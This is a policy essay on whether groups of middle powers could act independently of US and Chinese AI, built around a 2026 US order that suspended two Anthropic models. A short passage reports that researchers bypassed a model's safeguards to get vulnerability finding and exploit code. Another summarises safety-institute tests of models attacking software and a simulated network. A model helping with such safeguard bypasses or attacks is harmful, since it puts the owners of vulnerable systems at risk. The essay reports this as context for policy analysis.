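# What would let a group of middle powers act independently in advanced AI

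## What does it mean to depend on another country's AI, and what would independence be?

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now mostly means large general-purpose models. Developers train these programs on very large amounts of text, images and computer code, and the trained models can write, program, analyse documents and carry out long tasks with little supervision. US companies build the most capable models, and Chinese companies are some months behind. Most other countries, including rich ones with strong universities and sizeable technology industries, buy AI from abroad or run copies of models that foreign developers have published.

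A middle power here is an advanced or large economy, other than the United States and China, that has real AI assets but cannot sustain frontier development alone. France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, South Korea and India are all middle powers, which some authors call "bridge powers". A bloc would be a group of middle powers that had bound itself to act together on AI and did more than issue joint statements. Whether a bloc could act on its own became a practical question in June 2026, when a US government order led an American company to switch off two of the world's leading models without notice to users.

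Four more terms recur. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the best capability available at the time. Compute means the specialised chips that developers use to train and run models, along with the data centres and power those chips need. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters (the weights), so anyone with enough compute can run a copy. A closed model stays on servers that its developer or a cloud partner controls, and customers use it over the internet. An export control is a legal restriction on supplying a technology to foreign countries or persons. Under American law, a company can "export" a technology to a foreigner who is already in the United States.

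### The parts of an AI system and who supplies them

Chips are the part of AI that the fewest countries can make. Singh and Sengupta (2025) point out in *Sovereign AI* that American firms design most advanced AI chips and factories in Taiwan and South Korea manufacture them. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that print the finest patterns on those chips. Each of these steps is a chokepoint, meaning it has so few suppliers that they can stop others by withholding it, and several of these chokepoints are in middle powers. The two leading countries also depend on others. Singh and Sengupta note that the United States buys critical minerals for chip production from overseas partners, while China relies on American semiconductor technology. The United States has brought many of the suppliers into Pax Silica, a supply-chain group it leads.

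AI also needs data centres and the electricity to run them. A data centre's owner can matter more than its location. One outside Frankfurt, for example, may belong to an American cloud company, which then answers to American law as well as German law. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo by 29 researchers and policy specialists, puts the American share of the world's AI compute at about three quarters.

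Data and researchers are spread more widely. Most of the data that developers use for training is on the public internet. The expensive data is material that experts have labelled or written for training, and private companies usually own it. Abecassis and colleagues find that 87 of the 100 most-cited researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. This somewhat overstates the middle powers' strength, since a Canadian who has spent ten years at a Californian laboratory would still count.

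The models and the applications built on them are at the top of the chain. The American and Chinese lead is clearest in the models. Local firms everywhere build the applications, such as a hospital's dictation tool, a bank's fraud checker or a ministry's translation service. An application can look entirely domestic even if it sends every request to a foreign company's servers.

A part's scarcity doesn't determine how quickly its loss would hurt. Chips are very scarce, but installed chips keep working for years after their maker stops selling them. Several good closed models are on the market, but a customer can lose access to any of them in an afternoon.

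### Dependency or weakness

Abecassis and colleagues argue that a state without its own frontier model, or the hardware to train one, has two bad options. It can adopt American or Chinese systems and become dependent on them. The supplier could then copy sensitive data that passes through its models, degrade or cut the service, keep the best capabilities for itself, build its own values into systems that people in other countries use every day, or charge more. Or the state can hold back from adopting foreign systems and become weak. Countries at the frontier would pull ahead in productivity, science and military operations, and the gap would widen if AI starts to speed up AI development.

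The memo argues for a joint development project, and its case relies heavily on the dilemma between dependency and weakness. It compares four ways of getting access to frontier AI (importing closed models, adopting open ones, backing a national company, or forming a multinational partnership) and finds unacceptable trade-offs in all but the last. One could reply that the choice between dependency and weakness is a matter of degree. A government can use foreign systems heavily and also pay to maintain a fallback, giving up some money and perhaps some quality but keeping the technology. The dilemma is sharpest where no fallback exists or where the fallback is much worse than the original. How often that happens is an empirical question that the memo does not settle.

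In November 2025, earlier than most, the paper correctly listed a full cut-off of service among the risks of dependency. No government had yet imposed one on a frontier model.

### How a central position becomes pressure

The standard account of the mechanism comes from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who named it "weaponised interdependence" in a 2019 article in *International Security*. They argue that banks, internet companies and manufacturers tend to connect to whoever already has the most connections, so networks that began open and scattered end up running through a few hubs. Most participants gain from this, and it can happen without anyone planning it. But each hub is physically and legally based in some country, whose government can give it orders.

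Farrell and Newman describe two ways a government can use that power. It can watch what flows through the hub, which they call the "panopticon effect", or shut someone out of the hub, which they call the "chokepoint effect". Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgium-based messaging service that banks use to arrange international payments. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT data to trace terrorist finance, and in 2012, under European law and heavy American pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks. To use a hub in either way, a government needs jurisdiction over it and the domestic laws and agencies to exercise that jurisdiction.

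A closed AI model is an unusually clear example of a hub, because every request goes to the provider, which makes both effects possible at once. When Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude models, released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it required that customer data be kept for 30 days. It said this was to study and stop attempts to get around the model's safeguards, which is very different from espionage. But it still means that a company that must obey American orders holds a month of foreign customers' requests.

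Farrell and Newman recognise that the mechanism has a limit. States that fear exclusion look for ways round the hub, and every use of the chokepoint gives them another reason to do so. How far they get depends on how hard the hub is to replace. Leaving SWIFT is difficult because the other banks use it. Shared use matters less for an AI model, since a hospital in Lyon gains little from a hospital in Osaka using the same one. Customers stay because the model is better than the alternatives, and that advantage can shrink.

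### The suspension of June 2026

In early April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software, for defensive use in a closed programme called Project Glasswing. The first partners were mainly American, though the British AI Security Institute could also test the model, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. European officials also wanted access. On 1 June Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, would join. The next day Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the programme was being extended to some 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which first had to meet the company's security requirements. The announcement named no European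 body. ENISA had been offered access but did not yet have it, and heise online described the terms and date as still open.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners.

On Friday 12 June at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a US government order restricting access to two of its models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day, the company had to end all access by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, and the letter gave no specifics of the security concern. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the order as a Commerce Department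 directive requiring Anthropic to get a licence before any export or transfer of the models to a foreign person anywhere. The requirement took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Older Claude models, such as Opus 4.8, stayed available.

By Sunday a European Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, had said that emergency measures of this kind should not discriminate against partners (Bertuzzi, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). On Monday 15 June the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called the order a further step towards making it normal for a government to cut foreigners off from a service. On Tuesday Nolan wrote that Washington had for the first time used what some Europeans had been calling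 a "kill switch" (*The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, 2026). On Wednesday 17 June, at Evian in France, Emmanuel Macron led talks between the G7 leaders and the heads of AI companies on ways to deploy the most advanced models through "trusted partners" (Bloomberg, *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models*, 2026). The British government meanwhile lobbied for an exemption, but a source told the *Telegraph* that there was "zero chance" of one (City AM, *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*).

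The United States lifted the controls in two steps, and Americans regained access first. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of organisations and for Anthropic's foreign staff. He kept the controls on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and on 1 July Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide, nearly nineteen days after it became unavailable.

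Foreigners did not regain access to Mythos 5 on that date, although the government's notice, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, covered both models. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations and was still coordinating with the government over its other domestic and international partners. ENISA began testing it only in September. Techzine, a European technology news site, reported that part of that delay came from months of bargaining over the scope of access. Still, Washington continued to have a say over which foreign partners got the model after the legal control ended.

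| Who | What stopped on 12 June | When it came back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customers, American and foreign | Fable 5 | 1 July |
| US organisations on the approved list | Mythos 5 | From 26 June |
| Anthropic's foreign employees | Both models | Mythos 5 from 26 June; Fable 5 after 30 June |
| ENISA | Its planned entry into Project Glasswing | September, without the newer Mythos 5.1 |

Accounts differ on how much access European institutions lost. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists ENISA and NATO among the bodies that the order cut off, but it also reports that Anthropic was still negotiating with ENISA days earlier, which fits the September start better. Some Glasswing participants kept the older Mythos Preview, according to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*. The disruption to ordinary business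 was probably wider than any list of institutions suggests. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned companies to search their internal tools, sales platforms and automated agents for hidden calls to the two models, which implies that many did not know where they were using them.

### Were allies the target?

Two explanations for the order circulated. In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). By Anthropic's account, the trigger was a report from Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak") and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write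 code that exploited one. The explanations are compatible, because if the safeguards could be bypassed, a hostile intelligence service could buy an ordinary subscription and get some of what Washington wanted to keep from it.

Anthropic disputed how serious this was. It tested the same tasks on other models and reported that several weaker ones found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Anthropic has an interest in making this claim, but if it is correct, the order denied allies a capability that China already had. Administration officials told Axios that the company had failed to take the concerns seriously.

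Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later told a congressional committee that the order was based on an assessment of the risks of spreading the model, S&P Global (2026) reported. He also said that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. The order was an "is-informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence. The State, Defense and Energy departments do not have to sign such letters, so the State Department, which has the most reason to consider British or Japanese reactions, had no required part in the decision.

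Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also questions the legal basis for the controls. It notes that Commerce relied on a rule about military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied it to every foreign national. It also questions whether answering a prompt is an export at all. American rules treat the release of technology to a foreigner on US soil as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, but a Fable user never sees the weights or the source code, and the bureau has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Commerce could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers (distillation). These legal doubts did not stop the controls from taking effect in June. Anthropic complied the same evening, a plaintiff filed suit on 23 June, and the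 government lifted the controls a week later.

On this evidence, allies were affected only incidentally. The government aimed to discipline a domestic company's release and keep a capability from adversaries, and no American official is on record as asking Europe, Britain or Japan for anything in return for access. Officials told the *Telegraph* that any rollback was likely to apply globally, which also suggests that nobody was singling countries out. But being an ally did not help at any stage, which counts against a fully innocent reading. Euronews (2026) reported that Regnier challenged anyone to name a more trusted partner than Europe. His challenge made no visible difference to the terms.

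June 2026 showed that both of Farrell and Newman's conditions for weaponised interdependence hold for frontier models: the US government has jurisdiction over the hub and an office that can act on it within a day. The episode was not quite weaponised interdependence in their sense, because the people affected were not the target. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit the spread of models, and foreign governments can draw the same conclusion from his testimony.

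### A chip sold, stopped and sold again

A year earlier the United States had used the same kind of power over hardware, this time aimed specifically at China. Nvidia, the American company that dominates AI chips, had designed its H20 chip for the Chinese market to fall just under the limits in American export rules. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence too, and the company wrote off about 4.5 billion dollars in inventory and purchase commitments. In July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences. In August the administration disclosed that it would take 15 per cent of the revenue from those sales in return. By then, Chinese regulators were questioning the chip's security and discouraging local companies from buying it.

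China is not a middle power and has far more alternatives than one, but the case is still relevant to middle powers. Washington's aims changed between April and August while the chip stayed the same, and by the end permission had a price. China's reaction shows that this leverage is limited, because a buyer with a domestic alternative, even an inferior one, can refuse the offer. US allies have also seen how unstable the rules can be. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have capped chip exports country by country and put model weights on the control list, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, according to the Harvard Law Review essay.

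### The withdrawal test

These episodes suggest measuring a country's independence by what it could still do if an outside power withdrew its supply, rather than by how much of its technology is home-made. To pass this withdrawal test, a country or bloc must be able to keep its essential systems running, keep improving them, and refuse whatever demand came with the withdrawal. Autonomy, or independence, is the ability to keep acting when an outside supplier objects, and a country has it to the extent that it passes all three parts.

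In a hypothetical but ordinary European state of ten million people, the tax office sorts letters with a closed American model, hospitals use another for clinical notes, and the cybersecurity agency scans government software with the best model it can get. Nearly all of this runs in American-owned clouds. The state has one public supercomputer, a few strong university groups and no model developer of its own.

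If the June suspension were repeated and only the newest models disappeared, the tax office and the hospitals would keep running, because the previous models do their work nearly as well. The cybersecurity agency would fare worse, because an older model is good enough for its work only if attackers have nothing better. Axios reported that the June suspension set back allies' cyber capabilities in this way. If every American-hosted model became unavailable, the state would need an open-weight model already downloaded, chips under its own control to run it on, and staff who had rehearsed the switch. It could acquire all of these in a year or two for a modest sum, but it couldn't acquire any of them in an afternoon. The supercomputer would help only if the state had also decided in advance which services get to use it.

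Improving a model is harder. Singh and Sengupta stress that keeping control of a model means continually retraining, monitoring and correcting it, and that a country that uses foreign services for this work becomes dependent again with each update. The invented state could adjust an open-weight model to its own language and law, but it could not train a successor. It would have to wait for foreign developers to publish one and for foreign firms to sell it new chips. The state would fall further behind each year without any sudden failure. This is the "weakness" that Abecassis and colleagues describe, though here it has a different cause.

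The last part depends on the other two. Suppose the demand is that the state drop a tax on American technology companies. Let *c* be the state's monthly loss from managing without the withdrawn supply, *T* the number of months the supplier is likely to hold out, and *D* the harm from giving in, including the further demands that giving in may invite. Refusing makes sense when *c* × *T* is less than *D*. Fallbacks lower *c*, and the ability to hurt the supplier in return, for example by withholding something it needs, shortens *T*. Our state has few fallbacks and nothing to withhold, so it gives in unless the demand is extreme.

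The events of June did not test this part for any ally, because no one made demands of the allies. Anthropic did come under pressure, and it eventually promised the government earlier pre-release access to new models, fast reporting of jailbreaks, staff for joint research and a share of its compute. The company said this continued work it already wanted to do, and perhaps it did. But foreign customers regained access to Fable 5 through a settlement between Anthropic and the American government, and no foreign customer was a party to it.

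### Neither autarky nor a seat at the table

None of this requires a country to make everything at home. That would be autarky, and no country practises it in AI, the United States included. Singh and Sengupta, who treat sovereignty as a continuum, give the point a simple mathematical form. A government divides its budget among data, compute, models and "norms" (local languages and values), and these add up to a sovereignty score, *S*. It also chooses a level of openness to the world, *O*, between 0 (autarky) and 1. Openness brings benefits that grow ever more slowly, *g* ln(1 + *kO*), and an exposure cost that grows in proportion, *pO*. The government maximises

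*W* = α*S* + (1 − α) *g* ln(1 + *kO*) − λ*pO*,

where α is the weight it puts on sovereignty and λ is its sensitivity to risk. Setting the marginal benefit of openness equal to its marginal cost gives

*O*\* = (1 − α)*g* / (λ*p*) − 1/*k*,

so long as the result lies between 0 and 1. Autarky is the right choice only if the very first step of openness already costs more than it brings, that is, if λ*p* is at least (1 − α)*gk*. For a country that needs foreign chips to do anything at all, that is hard to believe.

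The formula helps rule out the extreme but is less useful for choosing a policy. It treats exposure as depending only on how open a country is, while the June case suggests that exposure depends on whom the country is open to and what it could switch to. A state that buys from three suppliers under three governments may be just as open as one that buys everything from a single American cloud provider, but it is much harder to coerce. Unlike the formula, the withdrawal test distinguishes between these two states.

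A country can have a say in the rules that govern AI without being independent in using it, or the reverse. The European Union writes binding rules for AI sold in its market, including American models, but those rules gave it no leverage on 12 June. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, complained that ENISA spent weeks petitioning a private American laboratory to see a model that could threaten Europe's infrastructure, and that Washington then showed it could block such access overnight. CEPS wants the EU's AI Office to be able to evaluate dangerous cyber capabilities in-house so that it doesn't have to rely on developers' claims. That would make the EU a stronger regulator, but it would not keep a hospital's AI system running through a cut-off.

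Conversely, a state could store open-weight models and chips, easily pass the first part of the test, and still have no say in how developers test the next generation or when they release it. Britain has had some say without being independent. Its AI Security Institute helped to probe Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch. In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute a chance to test it first, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London policy organisation, expects this to happen again, and called any British strategy that counts on the AI Security Institute for longer than two years "unserious".

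## Must an independent bloc own a frontier model?

Owning a frontier model looks like the surest way to pass the withdrawal test, and Abecassis and colleagues think it is the only way. They accept that a joint project would bring researchers home and leave useful data sets and infrastructure even if it fell short, but they argue that only "frontier-competitive capabilities" would make its members less vulnerable. Most other writers on middle powers disagree. Some want a bloc to control selected parts of the AI system and import the rest, and others want it to make itself too useful to cut off. The disagreement comes from different forecasts of how reliably the United States will keep selling and how much better the best model will be than one a few months older.

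### The case against settling for less

The cheap alternative to owning a frontier model is to run open-weight models or to copy the leaders' advances soon after they make them. Abecassis and colleagues' first objection is that licences restrict what users may do with open models. The licence for Meta's Llama, for example, prohibits most military applications. This objection has weakened, because the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 has no such restrictions, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

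Their security argument is better. They expect that once open models become dangerous enough, governments of the leading AI countries will press developers to stop publishing them, and open models will fall further behind closed ones. They also expect keeping up with the leaders to become more expensive. Training a model costs a great deal and serving one more customer costs little, so revenue flows to the leaders, who spend it on the next model. The follower needs a continuing subsidy, and meanwhile its whole economy works with weaker tools.

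A bloc with its own frontier model would still be exposed, because it would need American chips. The memo concedes this in its notes, where its timetable assumes that American chip sales continue. If Washington stopped those sales, the bloc could keep running its model but would gradually lose the ability to improve it. The bloc would therefore pass only the first part of the test with any certainty. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) concludes that no state outside the United States and China is credibly on the way to independent frontier capability.

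### Controlling some layers and importing others

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) proposes "modular sovereignty", in which countries keep control of the strategically important layers of AI and manage their dependence on others for the rest. They would pool whatever needs scale, such as large training runs, computing centres and testing, while each kept control of its own applications. They would concentrate on industrial AI, the systems that run robots, machines and plants, where American platforms are less dominant.

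China accounted for 54 per cent of the world's industrial-robot installations in 2024, so Brookings advises against competing with it on price. It recommends selling instead to customers who care who controls the system, such as hospitals, power grids, railways, ports and telephone networks. Its proposal starts with Noetra, a Japanese venture that is developing models for robotics with investment from 44 companies and organisations. Noetra's planned cluster will use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so the US government would still have leverage over it. Brookings suggests stockpiling chips, supporting domestic ones and keeping open-weight models as a fallback.

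Modular sovereignty would protect a power station better than a tax office, because it leaves much of the general-purpose layer to imports and open weights. The models that the United States withdrew in June were general-purpose ones. General models may also move into the industrial niche. In September Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that they had gone from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months on a test of whether they could follow furniture assembly from photographs. Following furniture assembly is far from running a steelworks, but general models have time to improve before Noetra releases its robotics-oriented model, which it does not expect until around 2030.

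Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) sets out four routes:

- **Specialise:** become indispensable in one segment, as the Netherlands did with ASML. A government has to guess which segment will matter in the 2030s and then hold on to it. Britain let Google buy the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014, which the paper counts as a major strategic loss.
- **Align:** commit to one superpower in return for privileged access. The United Arab Emirates did this with the United States, bringing capital and energy to the bargain.
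- **Share:** pool money, infrastructure and negotiating weight with other states, as the European Union tries to do.
- **Hedge:** assemble a mixture of American, Chinese, European and domestic systems and stay able to switch. Japan and Singapore have the expertise for this, but it is expensive to manage and can make every supplier suspicious.

A bloc has by definition chosen to share something, but that could as easily be a specialism or a purchasing contract as a model. Aligning with a superpower fits worst with independence, since it is, as Chatham House puts it, a bet that the superpower will stay willing and able to provide access.

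*RAND Europe's response to the EU Cloud and AI Development Act* (Shamir and Negele, 2025) recommends a form of specialisation it calls "strategic indispensability", in which the EU would host enough computing capacity to bargain for chips and models. It suggests a target of, for example, 15 per cent of the world's AI compute by 2030, compared with an estimated 4.8 per cent of supercomputer performance in March 2025. Hosting would make a cut-off more damaging to the supplier, but it would not prevent one. The June order applied wherever Anthropic's models ran, including on the big cloud platforms.

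### Buying from several suppliers

Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy and middle powers, thinks these countries should normally import frontier models. In *Import Imperatives*, he distinguishes three dangers. The first is that a supplier may raise prices or degrade the product, which a country can deal with if it is able to switch suppliers. The second is that a supplier may ration supply when computing capacity is short, as oil exporters do, and drawing on data centres in several places eases this. The third is that a supplier may cut the country off, so he recommends secure domestic computing for national-security work and a weaker model to fall back on. Because ordinary subscriptions guarantee very little, he would have governments negotiate framework agreements with developers, in some cases tied to building data centres.

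Buying from several suppliers is probably the best value for most purposes, but it protects a bloc only if the suppliers can't all fail for the same reason. Three American companies would compete on price, but an objection from the Commerce Department could cut off all three. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading American developers have already given the government approval rights over who may use their most advanced systems.

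### Making the United States need its allies

Forethought, a research group, takes the bargaining approach furthest. It expects American companies to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and advises middle powers not to try to match them. It argues that middle powers have leverage because the United States needs help to beat China. Forethought says they should support the United States diplomatically and militarily, host data centres, adopt American AI widely and buy stakes in the developers. In return, they should insist on the same commercial terms as American firms and comparable access for their armed forces.

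If Washington refused, the allies would turn to China, and ultimately threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment there instead of to the United States. Forethought admits that this is far outside what politicians now consider. Later, the allies would demand "kill switches", a means of destroying American data centres if the United States withdrew their access once it no longer needed their help. They would also keep their nuclear deterrents and press for a superintelligence that refuses to help crush other countries. Forethought concedes that a truly binding version might require America to hand political and military power to AI permanently, and that Americans might think this insane.

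Even on the milder terms, bargaining power protects a bloc only against deliberate exclusion. A threat deters a government only if that government is considering its allies when it acts, and in June the effects on allies were incidental. Japan would also be unlikely to redirect its chip equipment to China over a nineteen-day suspension. A bloc would therefore need working fallbacks in case it is cut off through carelessness. Turning to China would also make the bloc dependent on a government that can impose its own controls.

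Leicht's *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers* proposes a less alarming way for middle powers to make the United States need them. If AI multiplies what an economy can already do, German or Japanese factories give the United States more capacity to multiply, and their owners can trade that for access to frontier models. This is politically easy because it builds on industries that governments already want to support. But it works slowly, and it wouldn't help a hospital on the day its system went down.

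### Is a fast follower ever worth having?

A fast follower is a developer that aims to stay a fairly constant number of months behind the frontier, as Mistral in France and several Chinese companies do. In *The Moonshot*, written days after the June order, Leicht (2026) argues that a bloc has no strategic reason to create one. If American security agencies block access to frontier models, and those models matter as much as he fears, having the next-best model would not help the bloc. If the agencies allow access, importing frontier models would be cheaper than building a follower and would give the bloc better models.

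He adds that followers would struggle to keep up if the leading laboratories kept their best models private, because followers learn by using and distilling those models. The leaders also use their best models to write code, so a laboratory with better AI improves faster. If the frontier closed in this way, only a full frontier project would be enough, and he estimates that one would cost roughly 500 billion dollars over four years.

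The argument is sound if a government knows which world it is in and expects to stay there. In the space of a month, access to Fable 5 was open, then closed, then open again. Other models remained available, so few customers needed a follower that time, but a wider or longer cut-off would have been different. A fallback against such events is insurance. Let *p* be the yearly chance of a cut-off, *m* its length in months, *s* the monthly loss that a follower would save compared with the next-best fallback, and *F* its yearly cost to the bloc. The follower pays for itself when

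*p* × *m* × *s* > *F*.

If the chance of a six-month cut-off in any given year were one in five (an invented figure), a follower costing three billion euros a year would have to save 2.5 billion euros per month of cut-off to break even. That is plausible for a large bloc with no other fallback, but much less so if a downloaded open-weight model would do nearly as well.

Restrictions can also be partial. Fable 5 went back on general sale in July, while most foreigners still lacked access to Mythos 5. A follower could keep learning from Fable 5 and supply ordinary users if that model became unavailable too. But Leicht is right that a follower could not give a cybersecurity agency what Mythos 5 would have provided.

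For many other uses, a lag of months does little harm. Woodward and Rogoyski include much defensive cyber work here, such as sorting security logs, prioritizing software repairs and reviewing code. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, an article reposted by Wired-Gov (2026), makes the same claim for most of manufacturing, healthcare and shipping, but not for some military systems. Leicht replies that competition will make small differences matter, as in high-speed financial trading, where firms pay heavily to save microseconds. Few industries are like that today, but more may become so if AI does most of their work.

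Leicht grants that a developer behind the frontier could serve uses where the frontier doesn't matter, train on confidential data and slightly weaken American leverage. *Import Imperatives* suggests that close allies keep one such developer, perhaps Mistral, as a joint fallback if they are cut off. This is hard to reconcile with *The Moonshot*, which concludes that a project that misses the frontier is not worth pursuing. His main concern seems to be political, because a weak national champion fails slowly and governments protect it by making their own firms and officials use it. Modest support without compulsory use would avoid much of that damage.

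### How far behind are open-weight models?

Whether a bloc needs its own follower model depends heavily on what developers in other countries give away. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January. In October 2025 it had estimated three months. Epoch combines many tests into one score and measures how long ago a closed model first reached the open model's level. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in April, scored about 152, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153. The margins of error are several points wide, so the one-month change between estimates is weak evidence of a trend.

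A short lag can also hide a large difference in ability. In June, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 had matched an American model only 3.4 months older. Both scored about 51 on the index he used, while Fable 5 scored 60.

The lag is longer on cyber tasks. The British AI Security Institute estimated it at four to seven months in July, and Epoch's October figure was six to seven. The institute and its American counterpart also tested Moonshot's newer Kimi K3, as Woodward and Rogoyski report. On 41 recent flaws in a browser component, the most capable closed models gained full control of the program in about 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the best closed models in six or seven. The testers had switched off the closed models'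 safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get quite that performance. Still, a lag of only a few months produced these differences, which are the best evidence for Leicht's belief that the frontier can be decisive.

An attacker can download the same open model as a defender. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the update. A state that relies on an open model has what Woodward and Rogoyski call "a floor, not parity", because it roughly matches ordinary criminals but trails a hostile government that has a better model.

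The lag could shrink. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and other multi-step tasks that made Anthropic commercially successful. The lag could also grow if the leaders keep their best models for internal use or if Chinese companies decide to charge for theirs. The Chinese government might stop publication on security grounds. The US government was also reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open models in July, and companies including Microsoft and Nvidia publicly defended open weights.

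Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a state should store the weights and keep enough computing capacity to run them. They estimate that this capacity would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars for government and critical infrastructure. Nobody can recall weights that a state has already downloaded, but those weights won't improve. A shared follower model would matter most if the Americans cut off access and the Chinese stopped publishing, because the bloc would then have no other source of new models.

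### The strategies under three futures

The table shows how each strategy would do on each part of the withdrawal test if it worked as its advocates hope. Where access stays open, refusing means resisting a threat that the supplier never carries out.

| Strategy | Access stays open | Access sometimes cut | Frontier closed to foreigners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint frontier model | Run: yes. Improve: yes. Refuse: yes. | Run: yes. Improve: while chips arrive. Refuse: unless chips are at stake. | Run: yes. Improve: while chips arrive, at greater risk. Refuse: unless chips are at stake. |
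| Shared fast follower | Run: yes. Improve: yes. Refuse: usually. | Run: yes. Improve: at a lag. Refuse: usually. | Run: yes. Improve: at a growing lag. Refuse: weakly in cyber and defence. |
| Stored open-weight models and own compute | Run: yes. Improve: yes. Refuse: sometimes. | Run: yes. Improve: by adaptation. Refuse: in short cut-offs. | Run: yes. Improve: while others publish. Refuse: rarely. |
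| Modular sovereignty | Run: yes. Improve: yes. Refuse: sometimes. | Run: in protected sectors. Improve: industrial models. Refuse: sometimes. | Run: in protected sectors. Improve: industrial models, while chips arrive. Refuse: rarely. |
| Redundant imports | Run: yes. Improve: yes. Refuse: one supplier at a time. | Run: if suppliers answer to different governments. Improve: on the same condition. Refuse: one government at a time. | Run: on fallbacks. Improve: barely. Refuse: no. |
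| Alignment with one superpower | Run: yes. Improve: yes. Refuse: no. | Run: with an exemption. Improve: with an exemption. Refuse: no. |
| Bargaining power alone | Run: yes. Improve: yes. Refuse: if the counter-threat is credible. | Run: no. Improve: after a settlement. Refuse: at high cost. | Run: if the counter-threat restores access. Improve: on the same condition. Refuse: at high cost. |

A bloc can manage without its own frontier model if access to foreign ones stays open or fails only occasionally. It could import models from several suppliers and, during a cut-off, run stored models on its own compute. Having something its suppliers need would help it refuse their demands. These measures support one another and cost far less than racing to the frontier. If the bloc permanently lost access to frontier models, ordinary services would keep running on older ones, but it would have no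 good substitute in cyber defence and perhaps in military work. The shortfall would spread to other areas if AI sped up its own development.

Governments can't simply wait to see which future arrives. Leicht guesses that a well-funded project would need about two years to deploy a frontier model, and that it would initially depend on American chips, American coding agents and researchers hired from American laboratories. A government that closed access to the frontier could also restrict the chips and agents, and growing secrecy inside the laboratories would make their former staff less useful. A shared follower could maintain a trained team and working data centres, ready to expand. Leicht doubts that leading researchers would join anything built on Europe's existing champions, which many of them regard as failures, so a follower meant to preserve the option to expand would probably need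 new leadership from the start.

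## Could pooled resources build a frontier model, and at what cost?

Developing a frontier model costs the same whether five million or five hundred million people use it, but running it (inference) costs more with each additional user. Abecassis and colleagues base their case for pooling on this difference, because members can split the development cost while each pays for its own use.

Let *F* be the cost of development, *v* the cost of serving one user over the model's life, and *u* a country's number of users. On its own, the country pays *F* + *vu*. In a bloc that charges it a share *s* of the development, it pays *sF* + *vu*, so joining saves it

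(1 − *s*)*F*,

less whatever the partnership itself costs in negotiation, delay and sites chosen for political reasons. A member that pays a tenth of the bill saves nine tenths of *F*. It saves nothing on *vu*, and the two main cost estimates leave most of *vu* out. A bloc that had built its model would still need more chips to run it in its hospitals and tax offices.

### From one training run to a whole programme

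Abecassis and colleagues project the cost of each year's most expensive training run and most expensive cluster (a group of linked chips that can work on one model).

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One leading training run | $0.5bn | $1.1bn | $2.8bn | $6.6bn |
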